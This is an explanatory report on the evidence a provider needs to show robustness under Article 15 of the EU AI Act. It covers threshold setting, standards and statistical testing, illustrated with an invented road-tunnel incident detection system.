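# Evidence of Robustness in EU AI Act Conformity Assessment

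## What Article 15 requires and who checks it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses, imposes transparency duties on some others, and places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets those requirements. One of them, in Article 15, is that the system must be accurate, robust and secure. A robust system is, roughly, one that keeps working when real conditions differ from those in its developers' data.

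The Act sets no test or pass mark for robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) traces this gap to the Act's horizontal design, which sets general obligations for every kind of AI system and relies on standards for the technical detail. No robustness standard for the Act has been finished yet, so a company has to work out for itself what evidence would persuade a sceptical reader that its system complies.

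### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(1), it must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys, or be such a product itself. The product law must also require a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists those uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the examples of exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, remote biometric identification, and safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, where a failure could put lives at risk.

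The running example is an invented system from the transport category. A company sells software that monitors video from fixed cameras in road tunnels and alerts the control room to incidents such as a stopped vehicle or a fire. Under the Act, the company is the provider, meaning the party that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The tunnel's incident detection software meets both tests. Software that used the same cameras only to count cars would meet neither, and the Omnibus expressly excludes systems that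 serve solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes. The provider determines the intended purpose, but a new Article 6(1b) prevents it from avoiding the classification by labelling a system a convenience feature if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

### The text of Article 15

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that low variance in a performance metric over time could count as consistency, though they add that the tolerable amount depends on the context. Because the assessment comes before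 the sale, the consistency requirement means that the provider's file must include evidence about later performance. For example, if soot builds up on a tunnel camera's lens over a couple of winters, the evidence has to cover the second winter as well as the first day.

Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within the system or its environment, in particular through interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. For a system that monitors a road tunnel, that could mean overlapping cameras, or an alarm when a video feed fails so that the system doesn't treat the dead feed as an empty road.

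The same paragraph has a rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs come back as inputs and distort later behaviour. The rule does not cover a tunnel model that stays fixed after sale. Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 1 may still require the model's developers to address feedback loops, because a fixed model's outputs can change the environment it works in, which can make it less accurate.

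Paragraph 5 is about attackers. Systems must hold up when outsiders without authorisation exploit a weak point to change what the system is used for, what it puts out or how well it works. The paragraph then lists weaknesses specific to AI:

- data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data;
- model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on;
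- adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that the model makes a mistake (the paragraph also uses the term "model evasion");
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data;
- "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning.

Nolte and colleagues read "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific weakness, which excludes ordinary coding errors. To test whether a vulnerability is AI-specific, they imagine replacing the AI model with a rule-based program written by hand. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. A stolen password for the tunnel's camera network would still be a vulnerability after the replacement, but a printed pattern on the back of a lorry that makes a neural network overlook the lorry probably would not.

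Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most machine-learning work on robustness concerns only the model. The tunnel system also includes cameras, a network, a video decoder, alarm logic and an operator's screen, and a model with an excellent test score is no help if the network drops every third frame. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component individually and derive the system's performance from the results. This is a sensible minimum, but as they recognise, components can depend on each other in ways that separate scores miss, so providers will probably also need to test the complete chain from lens to alarm.

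### Accidents and attacks

Intent distinguishes the robustness problems in paragraph 4 from the cybersecurity problems in paragraph 5. If low sun at the tunnel mouth blinds a camera, the Act treats this as a robustness problem. Deliberately blinding the same camera with a laser is a cybersecurity problem, even though the model may receive a nearly identical image.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does. The term covers non-adversarial robustness, which concerns noise and distribution shift (a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use), and adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation. Nolte and colleagues propose that non-adversarial robustness corresponds to the Act's "robustness" and that adversarial robustness belongs mostly to its "cybersecurity".

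The split comes from the drafting history. The EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* counted resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, and so did the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, was the first official document to put resilience to attack under cybersecurity instead. Recital 27 of the final Act still includes it in robustness. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 adds to the confusion because it defines cybersecurity to cover accidental threats as well as deliberate ones.

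From here on, "robustness" alone covers both meanings, and each kind of evidence is listed under the paragraph it supports. A provider has practical reasons to keep the two paragraphs separate in its file. Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. Paragraph 5 also has shortcuts that paragraph 4 lacks. Under Article 42(2), a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can replace proof of compliance with the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

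The Digital Omnibus added a similar rule to Article 42(3) for systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A system that meets the conditions in that law is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The recital to the Omnibus limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers. A tunnel provider who relies on this rule therefore still needs evidence about attacks on the model, because a declaration that dealt only with passwords and software updates would not cover adversarial examples.

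### How much robustness is enough

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, paragraph 4 is stricter because it requires providers to keep improving resilience up to the technical limit, even after reaching an appropriate level, which could delay a system's release indefinitely.

Nolte and colleagues reconcile paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 15 by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification. For robustness, "appropriate" therefore means "as resilient as possible". They soften this stricter wording by reading it together with two other articles. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, provides for balancing measures against each other, and its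 paragraph 5 allows a residual risk (what remains after the provider's measures) as long as it is acceptable.

So "possible" means possible with recognised methods, for this use, without seriously compromising the other requirements. Suppose the tunnel provider could prevent nearly all false alarms from headlight glare by making the software wait ten seconds before it reports anything. The system would be more resilient to glare but worse at reporting fires. On this reading, Article 15 does not require the provider to add the delay.

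This seems the most workable reading available, but it gives an assessor only a basis for argument, with no numerical threshold. A provider has to show that it has not passed over a better method that its field already accepts, and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Turning that into a threshold is a separate problem. The required level of robustness can also change, because the state of the art moves and Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process. A level that was appropriate at the first sale may fall short a few years later.

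Paragraph 5, which covers attacks, omits the words "as possible". It requires systems to be "resilient", with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard than for accidents, reasoning that errors and faults are largely within the provider's control, while attackers adapt to defences. The wording supports this reading, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily, because Articles 8 and 9 limit both duties in the same way. An assessor who finds that an easy, well-known attack disables a tunnel's fire detection is also unlikely to excuse the failure because paragraph 5 lacks those words.

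### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the conformity assessment for most Annex III systems is internal control, which the provider carries out alone under Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation (the file that describes the system, its design and its tests) against the requirements, and verifies that development and post-market monitoring match that file. The tunnel system follows this procedure, assuming that none of the Annex I product laws covers the cameras or the software.

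Biometric systems, which include systems for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Under Article 43(1), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between procedures, one of which is internal control. (Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.) Where neither exists, the provider must follow Annex VII, which requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. A missing robustness standard can therefore take away a biometric system provider's option to assess itself.

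For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the Article 15 requirements become part of that assessment. This is the only paragraph of Article 43 that the Digital Omnibus replaced. In its new form:

- notified bodies that already hold a designation under a product law may assess AI systems too, if their competence has been checked, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028;
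- a system that falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III follows the product route;
- a manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment on the basis of harmonised standards may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The text does not resolve a tension between the last rule and another sentence in the same subparagraph, which says that manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment merely because their product contains high-risk AI. While no robustness standard exists, a manufacturer cannot have applied standards for all the requirements, so it seems unable to opt out of third-party assessment precisely because its product contains high-risk AI.

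The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws already protect people well enough that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply.

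A separate rule covers companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose AI model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and entrusts the work to notified bodies. The rule excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not apply to the tunnel provider even if the provider built its software on its own general-purpose model.

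Outside biometrics and regulated products, the provider is the first to assess the system. The people who choose the test data, run the tests and judge the results may all report to the same manager, who wants to sell the system. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on the market, can later examine the system and has rights of access to do so, but it will mostly start from the technical documentation that the provider wrote. Article 11 requires this documentation to demonstrate compliance clearly enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess it. The documentation is the main safeguard for a tunnel system that nobody outside the company has examined before the sale, and it works only if the evidence would convince someone with no stake in the result.

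### Standards and the presumption of conformity

In most EU product law, a company can avoid this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it gets a presumption of conformity. The burden of proof then shifts to the public authorities, according to the Commission's questions and answers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to legal requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements mapped there. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance by other means, and must do so when no standard has been cited.

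The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Its first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series called "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In February 2026 the draft looked nearly finished. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had finished going through comments at the end of January. The group's final version was about to go to the Commission, ahead of the enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote.

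The plan had changed by July 2026, when the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and included no part on robustness. Two new projects began on 4 August 2026. The German standards body, DIN, lists them on its *AI trustworthiness framework* pages as Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. DIN showed no draft of Part 5 that month. JTC 21 seems to have split up the old Part 2 and renumbered its contents. In November 2026, DIN still listed Part 2 under "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but anyone who follows that reference today will find a document on transparency.

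No robustness standard written for the Act can carry a presumption of conformity yet. The Commission cites a standard only after CEN and CENELEC have published it and the Commission has reviewed it, and Part 5 is at the very beginning of that process. The earlier draft, prEN 18229-2, was not cited either. In June 2026 its entry at the Serbian standards institute, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), carried no mark of citation. A provider can draw on international standards for methods, notably the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, but following them creates no presumption unless the Commission cites them. The Official Journal is the only authority on which standards have been cited, and a provider should check it on the day it signs its declaration.

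The Part 5 project on robustness began in August 2026 and would produce a public draft around December 2027 if it moves at the same pace as Part 2. DIN dates the start of the Part 2 project to September 2025 and its public draft to January 2027, about sixteen months later. The Part 5 draft could come sooner because the working group already has text from the old Part 2. The procedure has also become faster. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a standard to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves the enquiry comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC describe this as exceptional and temporary, so it may not apply to Part 5. If it does, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

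The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026, and providers may well have an official standard for attacks before they have one for accidents.

Even a finished robustness standard may not set a pass mark. The ISS entry for the old Part 2 described its scope as "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains. Such a standard could set out how the tunnel provider should choose a test and what it should record. But because the standard must also cover exam scoring, it seems unlikely to specify what share of stopped vehicles a camera must detect in smoke.

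### When the duties begin

The lack of standards is one of the reasons the Digital Omnibus gives for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 15 and the other requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so if the tunnel provider lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, it can go on selling identical units afterwards without a conformity assessment under the Act. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Many road tunnels belong to public authorities, so keeping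 an old design would delay this provider's compliance by less than three years.

If Part 5 moves at the same pace as Part 2, its first public draft will appear in about the same month that the duty takes effect for the tunnel system. It will then still need to be published, reviewed and cited. The first providers to assess their own systems will therefore probably have to show robustness from evidence alone.

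### Four kinds of evidence

Statistical tests measure how often the system is right on data it has not seen before. Testing on ordinary held-out data is relevant to the general duty in Article 15(1), and testing on shifted or degraded data is relevant to resilience to errors and faults under Article 15(4). In adversarial testing, which is relevant to Article 15(5), people or algorithms search for inputs that make the system fail. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a defined set can alter the output. It holds whether an accident or an attacker causes the change, so it can support both Article 15(4) and Article 15(5). Arguments from documentation connect design choices, procedures and test records to the claim that the system complies. They are needed for the parts of Article 15 that test scores cannot measure, such as backup plans and organisational measures.

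## Turning the duty into a claim that can be tested

A test cannot show that a system is "robust" in general, because the word does not specify what may change or how well the system must still perform. The provider has to replace it with a claim that a test could prove wrong. The claim can take this form:

> Within the intended domain D, under perturbations P up to size s, metric M stays above a threshold (or drops by no more than t), shown with confidence c.

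The intended domain is the range of inputs and operating conditions the provider designed the system to handle. A perturbation is a specified change that the system should withstand, such as smoke in front of a camera, and its size is the amount of change. The metric is the score the test measures, and the threshold is the score that separates a pass from a fail. The claim needs a confidence level because a test covers only a sample of cases, so a good result could be luck.

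### The parts of the claim

Tamponi and colleagues derive most of these parts from the common intuition that a robust model's output changes little when its input changes little. Before anyone can test this, somebody must decide which changes count, how large they may be, which output has to stay stable, and how stable. They group these decisions under "robustness of what", meaning the performance that must hold up, and "robustness to what", meaning the changes it must hold up against. In the form above, M and its limit specify the "of what", and P and s specify the "to what".

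They build on Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (the range over which stability should hold) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). Confidence has no counterpart in that scheme because confidence describes the evidence rather than the system. A detector's true miss rate could be 2% whether or not anyone had run enough tests to establish it.

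The form allows two kinds of limit, and each has a weakness. A limit on the performance drop, the difference between normal and perturbed conditions, can pass a bad system. For example, a detector that misses 40% of incidents in both clear air and smoke has no drop. Such a limit can also fail a system that has improved. Suppose an update cuts misses from 3% to 1% in clear air and from 5% to 4.5% in smoke. The system is better in both conditions, yet the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 3.5. A fixed threshold avoids these problems, but it could pass a system whose misses jump from 0.1% to 2.9% in light smoke, even though such a steep rise suggests that the system would fail in slightly thicker smoke. A provider is usually better off using both.

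### Choosing the metric and the perturbations

The choice of metric depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with a shoplifter detector. The filter selects harmless videos, so it needs high precision (the share of selected items that belong there), even if it rejects some acceptable ones. A shop may accept false alerts if the detector catches most shoplifters, so the detector needs high recall (the share of real cases that the system finds). The tunnel system is closer to the shoplifter detector, and its main metric is the miss rate, which is one minus recall.

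An aim such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test. Tamponi and colleagues name three factors that narrow the choice of perturbations to test: the use case, the data and the model. Attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, for example, but hardly matter for an epidemiologist's forecast of a virus's spread. Images can be degraded by noise, blur and weather, and text by typos and substituted words. The model matters because batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack. In the tunnel, the relevant perturbations are smoke and headlight glare from the use case, dropped frames from the video data, and adversarial patterns, to which the neural network is vulnerable.

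Each perturbation also needs a size. In its robustness guide, AESIA (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that should still recognise a car after a 5-degree rotation. Another example is a system for detecting false reports, whose developers test it by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report. The second test is flawed because a random change can delete a "not" or alter a date, which may change the correct answer. A perturbation is a fair test only if the correct output stays the same or the tester knows what the new one should be.

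Even systems that look alike can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used for images, that detect disease:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen | The same hospital, and a US dataset |
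| Perturbation | Six attack methods, each at three strengths | A different population |
| Metrics | AUROC before and after; how often attacks succeed | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Tamponi and colleagues say the tests differ because tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray system has to work on new populations. A provider could not simply copy either study, because Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. The kidney system would also need tests for accidental changes. The provider of the X-ray system would need a threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change), even if only to justify light testing against attacks.

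The tuberculosis test changed the labels as well as the population. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, whereas the American labels marked features associated with it, so a fall in AUROC could come from either change or both. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, which limits its use for any system that raises alarms. If smoke lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but an alarm with a fixed cut-off would miss more incidents.

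### The tunnel system and its thresholds

The tunnel system, a safety component in road traffic under Annex III, uses a neural network to detect stopped vehicles and people on the carriageway. When it detects either, the software alerts the control room and closes the lane with overhead signals. The claims below cover the detection of stopped vehicles and people. The system's fire alerts would need separate claims.

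The provider first has to define a miss. Here, the system misses an incident if it has not closed the lane within 15 seconds. Suppose a busy tunnel has 400 incidents a year. Radar sensors beside the road act as a backup, and they catch 11 of every 12 incidents that the cameras miss. The provider and the tunnel's owner agree that at most one incident a year may escape both. The cameras may then miss 12 incidents a year, which gives the threshold:

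12 ÷ 400 = 0.03, or a miss rate of at most 3%.

The miss rate allowed for the cameras depends mostly on the backup sensors. Without the sensors, the cameras could miss only one incident in 400, or 0.25%. If the sensors caught five in six of the incidents the cameras missed, the limit would be six misses a year, or 1.5%. The calculation must use the sensors' success rate on incidents that the cameras have already missed, which may be worse than their overall rate, since a motorcycle lying flat could escape both. This rate also depends on the type of sensor. Induction loops buried in the road detect metal and would miss a pedestrian. The provider's file therefore needs evidence about the sensors, and the intended domain has to exclude tunnels that lack them.

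Thick smoke needs a separate limit because incidents in smoke are probably the most dangerous, and an overall miss rate would not reveal a system that missed nearly all of them. Smoke hides objects from any ordinary camera, though radar still works, so the provider allows the miss rate to rise by 3 percentage points. A system that misses 3% of incidents in normal conditions may therefore miss up to 6% in smoke. If 10 of the 400 incidents each year happened in smoke, this allowance would add at most 0.3 misses a year.

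"Thick" also needs a number. The cameras stand close enough together that no point on the road is more than 50 metres from one, so the provider sets the limit at smoke that cuts visibility to 50 metres. The complete claims are:

- In the intended domain and normal conditions, the system misses at most 3% of incidents, shown with 95% confidence.
- In smoke that leaves at least 50 metres of visibility, the miss rate is at most 3 percentage points higher than in normal conditions, shown with 95% confidence.

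The second claim also covers lighter smoke, so the provider should test several densities and not only the thickest. The provider also has to plan for smoke beyond the limit, even though it is outside the intended domain, because AESIA expects a high-risk system to detect when it is operating outside its domain. In the tunnel, the software should warn the control room that the cameras can no longer see the road, rather than report an empty lane. A separate claim has to limit false closures, because a system could avoid every miss by keeping all lanes closed.

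### Fixing the threshold before the test

Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, leave Article 9 unchanged. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on how often a system may fail. On that reading, the tunnel system can miss a single vehicle and still pass, but it fails if its miss rate is above 3%.

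A common fault is to set the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the tunnel system misses 3.6% of incidents in its test, and the team then decides that 4% would be safe because the radar is better than expected. The team may be right about the radar, but if it can change the threshold whenever the result is disappointing, the system cannot fail the test, and an assessor learns nothing from a pass.

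AESIA's six-step method for assessing robustness rightly starts with objectives and metrics, then moves through planning, experiments, analysis and interpretation to a decision. If the result is insufficient, the provider may add objectives or metrics, or rethink the experiments, and repeat the cycle until the system reaches the goal. This is ordinary engineering during development, but as the final test before sale it would defeat the purpose of Article 9(8), because a provider that can revise its metrics after every failure will probably pass in the end. The provider should therefore finish revising, record the claim with a date, and only then run the final test, on data not used in the revisions.

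### Where a threshold can come from

Article 9(8) specifies when providers must set a threshold but gives no number. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but states that it does not specify acceptable levels.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses where such a number could come from. The paper is about the Act's accuracy requirement, but its reasoning applies equally to robustness. One option is to compare the system with the people or the procedure it replaces. In the paper's example, software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. It can be hard to choose the right comparison, for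 example between the average human and the best one. When a system does something new, there is nothing to compare it with, so the provider has to analyse the possible harms and decide whether they are acceptable.

The state of the art is another source. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines it as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time and equates it with generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider can therefore look at what established products achieve.

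These sources can give very different answers. Suppose that staff watching the tunnel's screens used to miss 10% of incidents. A threshold of 10% would mean that the software was no worse than the staff, but it would allow 40 misses a year, compared with 12 under the 3% threshold from the analysis of harm. If comparable products miss only 1%, the 3% threshold would be tolerable in terms of harm but hard to reconcile with the duty to be "as resilient as possible".

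For a safety system, the analysis of harm is the best starting point because it is the only one of the three that considers what happens to people after a failure. The state of the art can then make the threshold stricter. Past human performance is useful mainly as a warning, since a new system that does worse than the staff it replaces needs a very good justification. Somebody still has to make the value judgement that one undetected incident a year is acceptable, and the file should record who made it and why.

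### Claims that pass too easily

A threshold offers no protection if the provider can change the metric it applies to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well.

The same thing can happen in the tunnel. Suppose the provider tests the system on 50,000 video clips, of which 1,000 show an incident. The system misses 50 incidents and raises 250 false alarms on the other 49,000 clips.

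| Metric | Calculation | Result | Limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% | Fail |
| Overall error rate | (50 + 250) ÷ 50,000 | 0.6% | Pass |
| Overall error rate of a system that never raises an alarm | 1,000 ÷ 50,000 | 2% | Pass |

An assessor would probably spot a switch from miss rate to overall error rate, but a change in the definition of a miss is harder to notice. If the system closed the lane between 15 and 60 seconds after the incident began in 30 of the 50 misses, raising the limit to 60 seconds would leave 20 misses. The miss rate would fall from 5% to 2%, and the system would pass under a metric with the same name. Combined scores such as the F1-score can also hide problems. The F1-score merges precision and recall into one number, so a reader cannot tell whether the system misses incidents or raises false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that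 separate metrics make a provider's priorities easier to see, although each metric then needs its own threshold.

A claim that names a perturbation but not its size has a similar loophole. "The system works in smoke" is true even if it works only in a thin haze. The provider could run an honest test, report an excellent result and still leave the tunnel's owner with a false idea of how the system would perform in a fire.

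Other claims describe only the model when the duty covers the whole system. Suppose the tunnel's neural network misses 2% of incidents on recorded clips, which is below the threshold. If the network link or the lane signals fail independently in another 2% of incidents, the whole chain misses 1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%, or about 16 incidents a year, and the system does not meet the threshold. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, similarly expects standards to set security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where protections for a model or dataset cannot be perfect. Tests of the model are still useful for finding the cause of a failure, but the threshold has to apply to whether the lane is closed.

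### Should standards set the thresholds?

So many free choices make the task harder for honest providers and leave room for careless ones to take advantage. Standards could remove some of these choices, but experts disagree about how specific the standards should be. The JRC brief favours requirements that apply across sectors as far as possible, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. According to the brief, standards may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. They would mainly give providers clear criteria for choosing measures and define the test conditions.

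Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both that general and precise enough to use. They want general standards to define shared principles and terms, and domain-specific standards to list the relevant perturbations and guide the choice of tests and thresholds. Because standards become outdated quickly, they also propose a repository of good practice where providers could contribute new methods. The strongest argument for their plan is that providers who choose their own perturbations can choose easy ones. But every domain would need its own experts and agreement, and the general standard on robustness is already late.

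The Commission's standardisation request, M/593, partly supports both sides. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the 2023 original, allows sector-specific specifications but does not require them. At a minimum, standards must cover "a range of technical solutions and options" that a provider can assess in light of its system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone could hardly fulfil the request. That goes further than the text, since a general standard with a good range of tests would seem to meet the minimum. The request is also less demanding on robustness than on accuracy. It calls for accuracy metrics and levels specific to certain systems where this is justified, but for robustness it requires only that standards cover everything in Article 15(4).

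Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across such varied uses, and they expect even task-specific standards to avoid the hard value judgements. For example, a draft standard listed on iTeh Standards' *M/593* page covers the evaluation of computer vision systems, including how to select, implement and interpret metrics, but its stated scope does not mention pass marks.

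More sector-specific work may follow for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together (see the Future of Life Institute's copy). The tunnel system may gain little from these standards because it is high-risk under Annex III.

A standard for road tunnels could fix the density of the test smoke, the time limit for an alarm and the definition of a miss, because these should not depend on who sells the system. A 3% limit on the miss rate would not suit every tunnel, because the right limit depends on the backup. The same camera system in a tunnel without road sensors would need a limit of 0.25%. The standard could instead prescribe how to calculate the limit and require each provider to publish the figures it used.

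## Testing on held-out data

A neural network can memorise its training data, so a good score on that data is weak evidence of how it will perform on other data. Developers therefore hold some data back, never use it to build or adjust the model, and test the finished system on it. AESIA describes robustness as maintaining accuracy on inputs outside the training and validation data but within the system's domain. A held-out test covers the simplest case, in which the inputs are new but the conditions are normal.

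Testing on held-out data relies on the same reasoning as an opinion poll. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, its failure rate in the test will probably be close to its failure rate in use, and probability theory gives a bound on how far apart the two are likely to be. This holds regardless of how the model works, which is useful for neural networks because their workings are hard to inspect.

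### The sampling assumption

The argument fails if the test cases differ from future cases in some way that affects the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. In its 2026 announcement *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error because it accounts for chance in which questions were selected. A claim under Article 15 is about future incidents, so it needs generalised accuracy.

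The tunnel provider has 2,000 video clips, each showing one stopped vehicle or one person on the carriageway. A tunnel with 400 incidents a year would take five years to supply that many, so the provider will be tempted to stage some. Staging would make the test easier, because a clean van parked in the middle of an empty lane during a night closure is easier to detect than a grey car stopped in heavy traffic. A better source is every incident from a fixed period in a range of tunnels like those the provider will sell to, without removing any afterwards. The provider should also replay each clip through the complete chain, from video feed to lane signal.

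### From a count of misses to a limit

Suppose the system misses 40 of the 2,000 clips. The observed miss rate is 2.0%, below the 3% threshold, but the claim also requires 95% confidence, so the provider needs an upper limit on the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates one exactly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of misses in n independent clips. After k misses, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

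Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

For 40 misses in 2,000 clips, p is about 2.6%, so the system passes. It could have missed up to 47 clips and still passed. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a true miss rate of 3% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

When there are no misses, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the number of clean passes a provider needs:

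n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% (the tunnel without road sensors) | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test with 99 clips needs little data, but a good system can easily fail it. A system with a true miss rate of 2% would get through 99 clips without a miss only about 14% of the time, and a single miss raises the requirement to 157 clips. With 2,000 clips, the same system would pass nearly nine times in ten. The provider should therefore choose the sample size based on the miss rate it expects, and treat the sizes in the table as minimums.

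Clopper-Pearson has critics. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, call it overly conservative, meaning that its intervals are wider than they need to be. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Their main target is the normal approximation, the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". In their simulations with 100 test cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The one-sided upper limits for the tunnel are:

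| Method | No misses in 99 | 40 misses in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Wilson | 2.66% | 2.58% |
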